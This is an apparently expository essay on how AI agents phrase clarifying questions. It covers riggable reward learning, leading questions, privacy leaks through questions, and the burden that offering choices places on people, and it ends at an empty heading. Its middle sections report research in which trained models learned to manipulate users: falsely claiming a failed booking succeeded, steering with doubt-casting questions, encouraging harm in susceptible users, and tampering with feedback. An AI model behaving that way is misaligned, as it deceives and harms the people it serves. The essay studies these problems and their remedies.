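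The most useful test for an agent is probably whether a question would still have its effect if the traveller understood why the agent had worded it that way. "The flexible fare costs 90 more, and your last two meetings moved. Do you want it?" passes, because the traveller would want to know both facts. "Are you sure you want to risk the cheap fare?" works by making one answer feel foolish, and a traveller who noticed that would have good reason to give the question less weight. The test is harder to apply when the agent mentions only true and relevant facts but leaves out others, especially if the agent or its developer gains from a particular answer.

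Sometimes the agent should accept that there is no preference to find. If the traveller chooses the hotel by the office but would pay more for the one by the sea, the agent can book whichever is easier to cancel and record no preference in the traveller's profile.

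## Can an AI choose its questions to get the answer it wants?

Suppose an agent that books hotels is rewarded for satisfying whatever preference a traveller states. If good hotels are easier to find near the office than by the sea, the agent earns more reward when the traveller says "office". Since wording can shift people's answers, the agent can raise its reward by rewording the question, without finding a better room.

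*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. In its main example, a child asks one parent which career to aim for and treats the answer as final. Succeeding as a banker earns a reward of 10 and succeeding as a doctor earns 1, because the example supposes banking is easier. The child's potential gain from choosing which parent to ask depends on what the parents would say.

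| What the child believes about the parents | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Kind of learning process |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | None, since either parent reveals the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | It may change the answer, but the child can't tell in which direction | Influenceable but unriggable |
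| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | It decides the career | Riggable |

A child who knows both answers in advance learns nothing by asking, and picks a career by picking a parent.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

Write h for everything the agent does and observes, and R for a reward function, which gives a score to each possible h. A learning process ρ gives each reward function a probability, P(R | h, ρ), of being the agent's goal after h. Write μ for an environment, which includes what each parent would say if asked, and ξ for the probabilities the agent gives to the environments at the start. The process is uninfluenceable if there is some rule η, linking environments to goals, such that

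P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

If a fixed rule determines how the agent's goal depends on its environment, the agent's actions affect its beliefs about that goal only by showing it which environment it is in. If no such rule exists, the learning process is influenceable.

Riggability concerns averages. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions after h, weighted by their probabilities, and let a policy π be a way of choosing actions. The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the sum

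Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) · e(h)

is the same for every policy. In the middle row of the table, the child can expect an even mixture of the two goals from either parent. In the bottom row, asking the mother gives the banker's goal for certain and asking the father gives the doctor's, so the process is riggable.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that will play chess as white or black, depending on a coin toss, and earn a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards without swapping the sides, so that it earns its reward when its opponent wins. Each reward is still equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the agent can now earn its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

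The main theorem concerns "sacrificing reward with certainty", where an agent picks a policy that is sure to do worse than another one by every goal it might end up with. An optimal agent never does this under an unriggable process. A process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its goals, with its structure unchanged, would lead the agent to do it. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 whatever the career. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father. Yet for either career, banker or doctor, asking the father would have been better by 1.

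Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents by trial and error on a small grid, where walking to a parent took time. When the mother was sure to say "banker", the agent still went to ask her, because only her answer could set its goal. When both parents would have said "doctor", it avoided them. Without an answer, its goal stayed half banker and half doctor, so it went for the banker's money and scored 4.9 by that mixed goal. By the doctor's goal it scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9. Rigging can therefore make an agent ask too much or too little.

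### A leading question that pays

Let the hotel by the office earn the agent 10 if the traveller asks for it, and the hotel by the sea 4. The question "office or sea?" gets each answer half the time, so its expected reward is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7

"You'll want to be near the office, won't you?" gets "office" 80% of the time, which is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8

Asking the traveller a leading question raises the agent's expected reward by 1.8. This is the increase in the chance of the easier answer (0.3) times the difference in reward (6), so the gain disappears if both hotels are equally easy. The agent doesn't have to want to deceive anyone. If training reinforces whichever wording scores higher, it will reinforce the leading question, even if that question takes longer and leaves the traveller worse off by 1 whatever they answer.

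Now suppose the agent's goal is to book the hotel the traveller had in mind before it asked, and each hotel is equally likely. The right hotel earns 10 or 4, as before, and the wrong one earns 0. With the plain question, the agent always learns which hotel the traveller had in mind. With the leading question, everyone who had the office in mind answers "office", and so do 60% of those who had the sea in mind, so 80% of all travellers again answer "office".

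| What fixes the goal | Plain question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the traveller answers | 7 | 8.8 |
| What the traveller already had in mind | 7 | 5.8 |

An agent that hears "office" after the leading question will be right only 62.5% of the time (0.5 / 0.8). Booking that hotel contributes 0.8 × 6.25 = 5, and the rarer answer "sea" contributes 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Leading the traveller now loses 1.2, because it makes the agent's evidence less reliable without changing the goal.

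This repair works only if the agent knows how its wording distorts answers. *The overfitting utility problem for value learning AIs* imagines an AI that can get people to answer "death" with a seductive question and "cake" with a dull one. If the AI assumes that people answer rationally, it can conclude that they value death in worlds where it asked the seductive question. The repair also fails when there is no fact to find, as with a traveller who had never thought about the sea and so had no hotel in mind.

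### Training on approval

Developers often train models on people's ratings, but the conversation may already have changed the person who gives the rating. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by letting the reward depend on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can alter. In one example, a system can turn a man, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but once converted he scores each later one at 100. A system that adds up the scores Bob gives at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. A system that scores the whole exchange by Bob's final views will convert him even if it plans only one step ahead.

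Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training language models on human preferences resembles this final-view objective, because people judge a response after reading it. They prove that in a simple class of models where a person has two possible states of mind, a system that adds up scores as they come has an incentive to influence the person if it plans far enough ahead and the new state of mind yields more reward on average. Planning less far ahead doesn't always help, since clickbait is rewarded immediately and does its damage later.

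In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a related result about flattery. If a model's agreeable responses score higher on average than its other responses, training on those scores will tend to make it agree more. Their proof covers statements that agree with the user. It could plausibly extend to questions that steer the user, but they didn't prove that.

In experiments, trained models have asked questions that come close to leading ones. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from simulated users. In one task the model had to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed, and users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted this. It learned to claim that the booking had worked,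 to ask for more details as if nothing had happened, or to cast doubt on the trip: "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" Two of these three tactics use questions, and the model learned the weather question because it scored well, without anyone designing it.

In another task, where users asked for support with personal problems, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who rewarded it for that, even when they were only 2% of the total, while behaving properly with the rest. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped somewhat, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose tasks in which they expected manipulation to be rewarded.

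*Who's in Charge?* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write several responses at a time, then picked the one scored highest by a preference model used to train AI assistants. The preference model sometimes favoured responses that could disempower the user, for example by making a value judgment for them, but it had no strong preference for such responses.

Assistants trained on real people's approval might word their clarifying questions to get easy answers, but this remains a conjecture. An assistant could learn to do this only if it tried different wordings in training, people's answers depended on the wording, and some answers led to more reward than others. Training with a simulated user that gives the same missing detail however the question is worded would not teach the assistant to do this.

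### Remedies and objections

Armstrong and colleagues propose fixing the goal by a counterfactual. An agent told to pursue whatever goal someone will write in an envelope in an hour has an incentive to write the goal itself. It loses that incentive if it is told to pursue the goal the person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. In the hotel example, the goal could be whatever the traveller would have answered to "office or sea?", even if the agent asks something else. This method makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but somebody has to choose the default question. In the grid experiment the default was to ask the mother, so her answer was correct by definition.

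The agent must also estimate an answer that nobody gave. *One-step hypothetical preferences* suggests estimating how a person would react to many short questions, each as if it were the first, and accepts that different phrasings will produce contradictory answers. The agent can't get many of these reactions by actually asking. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) expected a person's attitude to change after one or two questions, which would taint the later answers. A reader asked whether the earlier answers might be the tainted ones, since people think longer as they go on.

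A designer could limit the influence instead of removing it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping how far a system may move someone's preferences from where they would have gone under a baseline policy. If the plain question is the baseline, the leading one moves the chance of "office" by 30 percentage points. A cap of 10 points would cut the agent's gain from 1.8 to 0.6. According to the paper, the right baseline depends on context, so someone would also have to choose the baseline for this remedy.

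Another remedy is to reward the agent for what people endorse later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants on ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as whether a television had the resolution the buyer needed. In a test with 200 people, immediate ratings were almost equal, at 3.69 out of 5 for the new method and 3.74 for ordinary training. After people learned what they had bought, the rating was 3.71 for the new method but fell to 2.65 for ordinary training. Buyers regretted 23% of purchases with the new method and 64% with ordinary training.

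That is good evidence that later ratings discourage false promises. But the researchers had told each buyer what they needed, so the chatbot couldn't change whether the television met that need. If a leading question makes a traveller want the office hotel, the agent may keep its 1.8 because the traveller may still be content with the hotel a month later, just as the final Bob would endorse his conversion.

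Random choice takes the wording out of the agent's control. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar separation. The agent chose two actions independently, carried out one, asked for approval of the other, and learned only from that approval. In a simulated 3D world where agents could tamper with their feedback, a standard agent did so in 78% of episodes. An agent that learned from approval of the actions it carried out tampered in 18%. The agent with separate actions tampered in 6%, the same rate as an agent whose feedback was protected from tampering.

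The proof behind this method assumes that tampering adds the same bonus to the score of every action the agent might ask about, so the bonus cancels out on average. A leading question breaks that assumption because it favours one answer. Drawing the wording at random still stops the agent from choosing it, but doesn't make the answers accurate. With an even draw between the plain and leading questions, 65% of travellers would say "office", and the agent would expect 7.9 whatever it did. Adding a question that leads equally strongly towards the sea could balance the average, but each traveller would still hear only one version.

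A designer could also have a separate system write the questions, and not reward it for how easy the answer is to satisfy. This removes the direct incentive, but the separate system still needs some reward. If it is rewarded for approval, it may learn to write questions that people enjoy. If it is rewarded for predicting the answer, the leading question again earns more, because it makes the guess "office" right 80% of the time instead of 50%. The booking agent can also influence the questions through the information it gives the separate system about the hotels.

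### Is any wording neutral?

All these remedies face the objection that no wording is neutral. Even "office or sea?" puts the office first. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used "Which path do you prefer?" as their most neutral question when people compared routes in a simple game. In one experiment they changed it to "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would judge the routes by their expected results. Instead, the change most clearly led people to judge the quality of the decisions. With ten people per group, this is weak evidence about the size of such effects, but it suggests that even careful designers can misjudge how a wording will influence people.

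*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that some answers in training data express no preference at all. In one set of ratings, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The paper doesn't conclude that every preference is an artefact.

If the answer depends entirely on the wording, nothing true of the person beforehand settles the goal, so the designer has to decide which version of the person counts. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding and found that each could reward unwanted influence or make the system too cautious. The most cautious allows a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing, so in Bob's case it allows only doing nothing.

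Even without a neutral wording, a designer can remove the agent's incentive to slant the question by settling the wording before anyone knows which hotel will be easier to book. "Office or sea?" may still steer some travellers towards the office, but the agent can't reword it to steer more of them there when the hotels by the sea fill up.

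## What does a question reveal, and to whom?

Questions reveal information to the person who answers them. A traveller who knows that an agent asks everyone whether they want to stay near the office or the sea learns little from being asked. If the agent asks whether they will need to be near a hospital, the traveller may wonder what it has read in their email. Questions can also reveal information to outsiders about the person the agent works for, and the answers go to the agent and the company that runs it.

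### What the person answering can infer

Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, tested how much people infer from questions alone. They recorded interviews in which one student asked another six questions meant to elicit signs of extroversion, such as how she would liven up a party, and six meant to elicit signs of introversion, such as when she had felt left out of a group. Each woman answered both sets. Male students then listened to one set and rated the woman from 1 (introverted) to 7 (extroverted).

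| What the listeners heard | Introversion questions | Extroversion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 3.77 | 4.98 |
| Answers only | 3.49 | 5.47 |
| Both | 3.66 | 5.25 |

Students who heard no interview gave an average rating of 4.40. The listeners who heard only the questions recognized that the questions were biased but were still influenced by them. Those who thought the questions more biased drew more extreme conclusions, apparently because they assumed the interviewer knew something about the woman and had chosen the questions to match.

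A second experiment, with 198 students, tested that explanation. The researchers told half of them that the interviewer had never met the woman and had drawn the questions at random from a fishbowl. In this half, students who heard only the questions no longer rated the woman differently depending on which set they heard (the averages were 4.12 and 4.10). But those who also heard the answers still rated her as more extroverted after the extroversion questions (4.76 against 3.81), even though the questions had drawn out those answers. Swann and colleagues also re-examined 40 earlier interviews and found that people had gone along with the premise of a leading question 97% of the time, whether or not they had the trait it suggested.

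Accusations can work in the same way. *Incrimination Through Innuendo* (Wegner et al., 1981) studied how people respond to insinuations in the news. According to Swann and colleagues, people tended to think someone guilty whether they read an incriminating question, such as whether Maxwell had hit his teacher, or a denial that he had. Wegner later defined innuendo as a statement combined with a qualifier, according to *A catastrophic media failure?* (Majin, 2019). The 1981 paper also suggested that a qualifier could make matters worse if it seemed kind. If so, "I'm sure there's an innocent explanation, but did Dana claim for this hotel twice?" might harm Dana more than the question alone.

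Not every experiment supports this. People tend to find a statement more believable after seeing it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In two experiments reported in *Exposure to Headlines As Questions Reduces Illusory Truth for Subsequent Headlines* (Harris and Calvillo, 2022), seeing headlines as questions did not increase later belief in them, and even weakened the effect for later statements. This evidence comes from a conference poster and concerns belief in headlines rather than impressions of the person a question is about. The fishbowl experiment suggests that a question may influence people mainly when they think the asker has grounds for it, which could reconcile the findings.

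An AI agent may ask a question without any grounds for suspicion. It might ask a colleague about Dana's hotel claim only because an expenses form has a box for duplicates, but the colleague may conclude that the finance department suspects her. Nobody takes the questions on a printed form personally, because everyone fills in the same one, so the form is rather like the fishbowl. An agent that writes a new question for each person loses that protection. It can restore some of the protection by adding "I check this for every claim", if that is true.

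Questions also reveal plans. If an agent asks a hotel, "Would you hold the room at 180 if we confirm tonight?", the hotel learns that the traveller will probably pay 180 and hasn't booked elsewhere. The hotel can then refuse a discount it might have given to a guest who revealed less.

### What outsiders learn about the user

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a way to judge disclosures such as the one about the traveller's surgery. On her account, privacy requires that information move in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from, not that it stay secret. A description of such a movement has to specify whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared.

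| | A surgeon writes to the traveller's doctor | An agent writes to a hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it is about | The traveller | The traveller |
| Sender | The surgeon | The agent |
| Recipient | The family doctor | A receptionist |
| Kind of information | Details of the operation | The fact of an operation |
| Terms | In confidence, for treatment | None agreed |

Changing one row can make an acceptable disclosure unacceptable. The same surgeon's letter would break medical norms if it went to the traveller's employer. Under the theory, it is less clear whether telling the hotel about the operation is acceptable, because some travellers would mention it themselves if they telephoned, and nobody has yet settled what an agent may say on their behalf. Nissenbaum also allows that a practice that breaks with custom may be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one.

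The agent can often avoid the problem by asking about the room instead of the guest. "Is there a lift?" mentions no operation, though a receptionist may still guess. How much they learn depends on who else asks the same thing:

P(surgery | question) = P(question | surgery) · P(surgery) / P(question)

Suppose 2% of guests are recovering from surgery. If 60% of them and 10% of other guests ask about a lift, a guest who asks has an 11% chance of being in recovery. If 40% of recovering guests and only 1% of others ask about grab rails in the shower, a guest who asks about those has a 45% chance. The agent should therefore prefer common questions to rare ones when either would get it the information it needs.

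Tests suggest that language models don't make these distinctions reliably. In *PrivacyLens* (2024), Shao and colleagues gave models a record of an agent's work and had them take the final step, such as sending a message. Even when told to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in about 39%.

Mireshghallah and colleagues tested newer models in *CIMemories* (2025), using invented people with more than 100 personal facts each. Sharing a given fact was necessary for some tasks and inappropriate for others. Leading models disclosed up to 69% of the facts they should have withheld. GPT-5 leaked much less on any single task, but its violations accumulated from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. Running the same prompt five times brought the figure to 25.1%, because the model leaked different facts on different runs. Prompts that stressed privacy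 tended to make models share everything or nothing.

These rates come from invented people and cover messages in general, so they don't measure how often an agent's questions leak private information. Questions may be riskier than other messages because including background helps the recipient give a useful reply. The same applies to search queries. An agent that searches for "hotels in Lyon after a hip replacement" discloses a medical detail the search may not need, since "step-free hotels in Lyon" would also get it a list. The traveller is unlikely to see either query.

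The agent could ask the traveller before it tells the hotel anything, but "may I mention your operation?" is another permission prompt, and the traveller has limited attention for those.

### Who gets the answer?

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues examined whether an assistant could make some of these decisions itself. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a futuristic personal assistant. Each person saw 20 short scenarios in which the assistant could pass personal data to a tool, such as a travel booking service. For each piece of data, participants could choose to share it always, share it once, refuse once, or never share it. In five of the scenarios, the researchers added data that the task didn't need, and they warned participants that this could happen.

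The last column of the table combines the two "once" options, which both meant that the assistant should ask again next time.

| Type of task | Always share | Never share | Ask again next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% | 41.5% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 7.7% | 43.4% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% | 53.5% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% | 60.9% |
| All eight types | 33.8% | 10.7% | 55.5% |

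People were reluctant to give a standing answer, and the type of task only roughly predicted when they would. For travel tasks, they chose "always" for 50.8% of the data going to a weather tool but only 17.8% of that going to a cloud drive, which held documents such as passport scans.

Participants often withheld information that the task needed. They refused to share a child's name 65.1% of the time and passport information 54.0% of the time. But sharing too much was more common. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed some piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time, and when they correctly judged it unnecessary, they still shared it 38% of the time. No participant made the right choice every time, judged by what the researchers decided each task needed, though a participant might reasonably disagree with those decisions.

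Wu and colleagues then tried to predict people's decisions. They gave a language model, o3-mini, each person's earlier choices, age, education, gender, and attitudes to AI and privacy, along with suggestions from a second program that looked for people who had made similar choices. The combined system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. When it acted only on its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered just 25.9% of requests, and the person would have to decide the rest.

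The 85.1% is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers trained and tested the system only on "always" and "never" decisions, and 69% of those were "always". A program that shared everything would have been right 69% of the time. Without any record of a person's choices, the system did slightly worse than that, at 66.9%. It reached 77.7% after learning from one to four of the person's scenarios, so most of its usefulness came from asking the person questions first.

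Leaving out the "once" decisions also removed the cases where people had said they wanted to keep deciding for themselves. The study shows that a system can often predict a standing rule for someone willing to set one, but not that it can identify when it should ask.

Some of the system's mistakes are also more serious than others. It would have shared 15.2% of the data that people had said never to share. If an assistant wrongly withholds a passport number, the traveller can supply it later, but if it wrongly shares the number, the traveller can't undo the disclosure.

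Wu and colleagues designed their system to guard against dishonest or faulty tools, and assumed that the agent was trustworthy. The agent's operator may therefore hold a person's data even if that person refuses to share it with the tools. The operator can also learn from the refusal, since someone who refuses to share their child's name probably has a child. To ask fewer questions, the agent has to keep a record of what each person considers private, and that record is itself sensitive.

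### What a series of questions gives away

Someone who sees only an agent's questions can sometimes work out the answers. *Private Sequential Learning* (Tsitsiklis, Xu and Xu, 2018) analyses a learner who searches for a number while an eavesdropper sees each question but none of the replies. In one example, a shopper looks for the right size of a product on a website. The site records which products she views but not whether she finds them too large or too small.

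An agent could be in the same position when it tries to find the most a traveller will pay for a room. Suppose there are 16 price bands, numbered 0 to 15, and the traveller's limit is band 11. The agent opens a hotel page on a booking site, shows it to the traveller, and asks whether they would pay the price shown. The fastest method is binary search, which halves the remaining range with each question. The site's operator sees which pages the agent opens and knows how binary search works.

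| Page the agent opens | Traveller's reply | What the site can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Band 8 | Yes | Nothing yet |
| Band 12 | No | The agent moved up, so the limit is at least 8 |
| Band 10 | Yes | The agent moved down, so the limit is 8 to 11 |
| Band 11 | Yes | The agent moved up, so the limit is 10 or 11 |

After four pages, the site has narrowed 16 possibilities to two without receiving any replies. It could now show the traveller rooms priced just below their limit.

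The agent can hide the limit by running a matching search in the other half of the range. It opens band 8, then 4 and 12, then 2 and 10, then 3 and 11, always taking the lower band of each pair first. The traveller's replies still lead the agent to band 11, but the site can't tell which half contains the real search, so it can only narrow the limit to 2, 3, 10 or 11. This takes seven pages instead of four. To reveal nothing, the agent could open every band from 1 to 15 in order, which takes 15 pages.

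Tsitsiklis and colleagues worked out how many questions privacy requires in general. Treat the range as having length 1. Let ε be the width of the interval to which the learner wants to narrow the number, and δ the width that would satisfy the eavesdropper. The privacy level L is the number of guesses, each δ wide, that the eavesdropper would need to cover every number consistent with the questions. If 2ε < δ ≤ 1/L, then the smallest sufficient number of questions, N, satisfies

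max{log(1/ε), log(δ/ε) + 2L − 4} ≤ N ≤ log(1/(Lε)) + 2L

The logarithms are to base 2, and fractions round up. Binary search alone needs log(1/ε) questions, so privacy adds at most 2L questions. For a range of 1,048,576 values, a privacy level of 8 and δ = 1/8, the numbers of questions needed are as follows.

| Method | Questions | Does it hide the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 20 | No |
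| The paper's most efficient method | 33 | Yes, by the paper's definition |
| Matching searches in eight parts of the range | 143 | Yes |
| Asking about every value | 1,048,575 | Yes, completely |

No method can reach this level of privacy with fewer than 29 questions, so 33 is close to the minimum. The efficient method begins with eight long shots, each a pair of questions that would pin the target down if it lay between them. If one succeeds, the learner hides this by running a fake search elsewhere; otherwise, the learner runs a real one. The eavesdropper sees the same pattern either way and can't rule out any of the eight long shots.

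In practice, the eavesdropper wouldn't need to rule out the long shots. The chance that any of them succeeds is about 1 in 131,000, so the eavesdropper could safely assume that the search was real. Tsitsiklis and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also describe a version of the problem in which privacy has to hold on average, given how likely each value is. In that version, the number of questions has to grow in proportion to L, as it does with matching searches. For someone who faces a sensible eavesdropper, 143 questions is therefore a more realistic figure than 33.

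Errors in people's answers make this harder. *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping* (2019) extends the model to unreliable answers and notes that strategies designed for perfect answers don't carry over simply. The learner has to ask enough questions to overcome the errors, but questions clustered around the target would give it away.

### Decoys and attention

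Decoys are extra questions that hide the real one. An agent that followed the value-of-information rule would never ask them, because their answers can't change what it does. A designer who wanted decoys would have to add a separate value for secrecy to the formula.

Decoys add little burden when a machine answers them. The agent trying to learn the traveller's price limit can open seven hotel pages and show the traveller only the four that matter. The site records all seven visits, and the traveller answers no more questions than before. The agent must also space out its visits evenly, or the site may detect that it pauses for a reply after only some pages.

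Decoy questions take some of the attention of the people who answer them. Tsitsiklis and colleagues give the example of a firm that surveys customers to find the best price for a new product while a competitor watches the surveys. To mislead the competitor, the firm must also ask about prices it has no interest in, so customers spend time giving answers it will ignore. They may also take the real questions less seriously, which would make their answers less reliable and require still more questions.

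An agent asking a hotel receptionist about grab rails could hide that question among others about parking, breakfast, pets and the pool. The receptionist would then have to answer five questions instead of one, and might rush the answer that matters. The disguise also works only if agents send the same five questions for guests who have nothing to hide. Otherwise the list itself would suggest that a guest has a secret. Protecting a few guests therefore means asking five times as many questions for all of them. The hotel could avoid this by publishing the details of its bathrooms, which an agent could read without asking.

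## Who is responsible once the person has answered?

A receptionist who tells an agent that a shower has grab rails has to answer for it if the guest finds none. A traveller who picks a flight from an agent's list may have to justify the choice to a manager.

### How an offer can make someone worse off

An extra option seems harmless to anyone who chooses well, because they can turn it down. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin disputed this in *Is more choice better than less?* (1988), an essay he first published in 1982. J. David Velleman (1992), in *Against the Right to Die*, used Dworkin's ideas and earlier work by the economist Thomas Schelling to argue against giving patients a legal right to euthanasia. Velleman thought that death could benefit some patients and that doctors could rightly help them to die. But he believed that offering the choice would harm other patients, even if nobody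 ever chose wrongly. His argument has four premises:

1. Before the offer, a person has their present situation without having chosen it.
2. After the offer, they can keep that situation only by choosing to keep it.
3. Other people hold a person responsible for what they choose, and may ask them to justify it.
4. Having to justify keeping the old situation can be a real cost, and the new option may not make up for it.

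If all four hold, the offer leaves the person worse off whichever option they choose. Velleman's example is a patient who was content to go on living and must now justify living to relatives who bear the cost of care. If the patient fears losing their respect, dying may become the best option left.

The same thing can happen with a flight. Suppose an employee's company has always flown her out on Monday mornings, which is worth 10 to her. One week the agent asks, "There's a flight on Sunday evening for 120 less. Would you take it?", and her manager can see the reply. The Sunday flight is worth 8 to her, because she loses an evening at home. Monday is now worth only 7, because she would have to explain why her evening was worth 120 of the company's money. She correctly chooses Sunday and ends up 2 worse off than if the agent hadn't asked. The question removed her best option, flying on Monday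 without having chosen to, so Good's theorem doesn't cover this case.

Adding "no pressure" wouldn't help her much. Velleman argues that giving someone the chance to do a favour can burden them as much as asking for it. The agent can't easily avoid this by first asking whether she wants to hear about cheaper flights, because she would then have to justify not wanting to know. Having an option can also expose a person to pressure from outsiders. In another of Velleman's examples, a night cashier is safer without the means to open the safe, because robbers have less reason to threaten him. Fraudsters have a similar reason to target an employee whose "yes" releases a payment.

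The main objection is that withholding a choice is paternalistic, because it treats adults as unable to run their own lives. Velleman replies that paternalism means protecting people from their own mistakes, whereas his argument assumes that they make none. He holds that the person who makes the offer does the harm, and that the duty not to harm others is reason enough to withhold it.

This answers the charge as Velleman defines it, but somebody still has to judge who would rather not have the choice, and may judge badly or selfishly. A developer could use the same reasoning to have its agent hide cheap flights that pay no commission. In a later version of *Against the Right to Die*, Velleman accepts that some choices must be offered even though they harm some of the people who get them. Patients have a right to refuse treatment because nobody may drug or cut them against their will, and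 protecting that right gives some of them an option they would be better off without. By the same reasoning, unless a traveller has already given permission, an agent should ask before it spends their money or tells anyone about their operation, even if they would rather not be asked.

*Do we have too much choice* argues that neither psychological evidence nor broader social trends support limiting choice, and that people would benefit from having even more. This is still compatible with Velleman's argument, which requires only that some offers are harmful.

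### The burden of deciding

In *Tragic Choices* (2009), Botti, Orfali and Iyengar studied parents whose babies had died in intensive care after a decision to limit life support. The parents had made the decision in the nine American cases, and the doctors had made it in the ten French cases. Several American parents expressed guilt, and one said, "I felt I played a part in an execution." None of the French parents mentioned guilt. But the French hospital also gave parents more continuous care and less information about the alternatives, and trust in doctors differs between the two countries, so the interviews can't isolate the effect of choosing.

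To separate these causes, Botti and colleagues asked 177 American students to imagine being the parent of such a baby. The researchers randomly assigned them to choose whether to continue or withdraw treatment, to hear that the doctors had considered both options and decided to withdraw it, or to hear only that the doctors had decided to withdraw it. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. It leaves out students who chose to continue treatment, but including them gave much the same results.

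| Who decided | Distress | Confidence that the decision was best | Wish to swap roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parent | 7.35 | 6.77 | 2.74 |
| The doctors, who described the alternative | 6.61 | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| The doctors, who didn't mention the alternative | 7.53 | 5.39 | 4.48 |

Students who chose felt worse than those who heard the alternative but didn't have to choose. The choosers were also more confident that the decision was right, so doubt about the best option can't explain their extra distress. Leaving the decision to the doctors helped only when the doctors explained what else they could have done. Even so, the students who had to choose were the least willing to swap roles and give up the decision.

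A third experiment varied only whether the doctors said that, in their opinion, there was nothing to do but withdraw treatment. When they said so, students who made the choice felt no worse than those who didn't (6.81 and 6.89). When they didn't, the choosers felt worse (7.42 and 6.40). Botti and colleagues think the recommendation made choosers feel less like the cause of the death. An agent that recommends a fare might make a traveller feel less responsible in the same way, but the traveller may still have to explain the expense.

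Relatives often make decisions for adults who are too ill to decide for themselves. *Systematic Review* (Wendler and Rid, 2011) covers 40 studies of 2,854 people who had done so, most of them in end-of-life decisions. In the studies that measured it, at least a third suffered an emotional burden, which typically lasted months and sometimes years. They most often described stress, guilt and doubt. Grief accounts for some of this, and the studies couldn't always separate it from the effect of deciding. A few people were also satisfied that they had supported the patient.

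Many people who made decisions for a patient found it easier when they knew what the patient wanted. *Reconceptualizing the Experience of Surrogate Decision Making* (2009) distinguishes reporting a patient's wishes from deciding for them. An agent that manages an elderly woman's care could use this distinction when it questions her son. If it asks "Has she ever said whether she'd mind sharing a room?", he only has to report what she said. If it asks "Should we move her to a shared room?", it is asking him to decide, and he may blame himself if she is unhappy there. The agent should ask the first question before the second, which it may not need.

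Supporting people after handing them a decision may not help them much. *Care intervention on psychological outcomes among patients admitted to intensive care unit* describes a review of 13 trials of support for relatives in this position, such as ethics or palliative care consultations. The support made no consistent difference to depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress.

Being accountable for a decision may also change what people decide. In *Exploring How Accountability Affects the Medical Decisions We Make for Other People*, participants were more likely to refuse a treatment that carried a risk of death when choosing for someone else than when choosing for themselves. The paper found tentative evidence that they were thinking about who would hold them accountable. If an AI agent asks a manager's assistant which flight the manager should take, the assistant may likewise pick the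 one that is easiest to defend.

Few of an agent's questions are as serious as these, and most people will forget a choice of fare within a day. But even small requests can be unpleasant enough that people go out of their way to avoid them. In *Avoiding the Ask*, Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017) placed Salvation Army bell ringers at one or both main doors of a supermarket near Boston. Some rang the bell without speaking, and others also made eye contact and said, "Please give today."

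Hardly anyone avoided the silent bell ringers. When a bell ringer at one door spoke, nearly a third of the shoppers who would have used that door took a detour of about 70 feet to another one. Speaking also raised donations by 45% to 69%, so many people gave because someone asked them. Andreoni and colleagues estimate that the cost to shoppers of refusing and of avoiding the request almost equalled the money collected. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers overlooked a side door that some shoppers were using and had only 16 blocks of time to compare. A later replication also found that people avoided the spoken request.

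Requests for charity differ from most of an agent's questions because refusing them can feel mean. The closest parallel is an offer such as "Shall I add 12 to offset the carbon from this flight?" A traveller who had never considered it must now pay or refuse. The silent bell suggests a gentler design, in which the booking page lists the option and the agent doesn't mention it.

### Why people still want to decide

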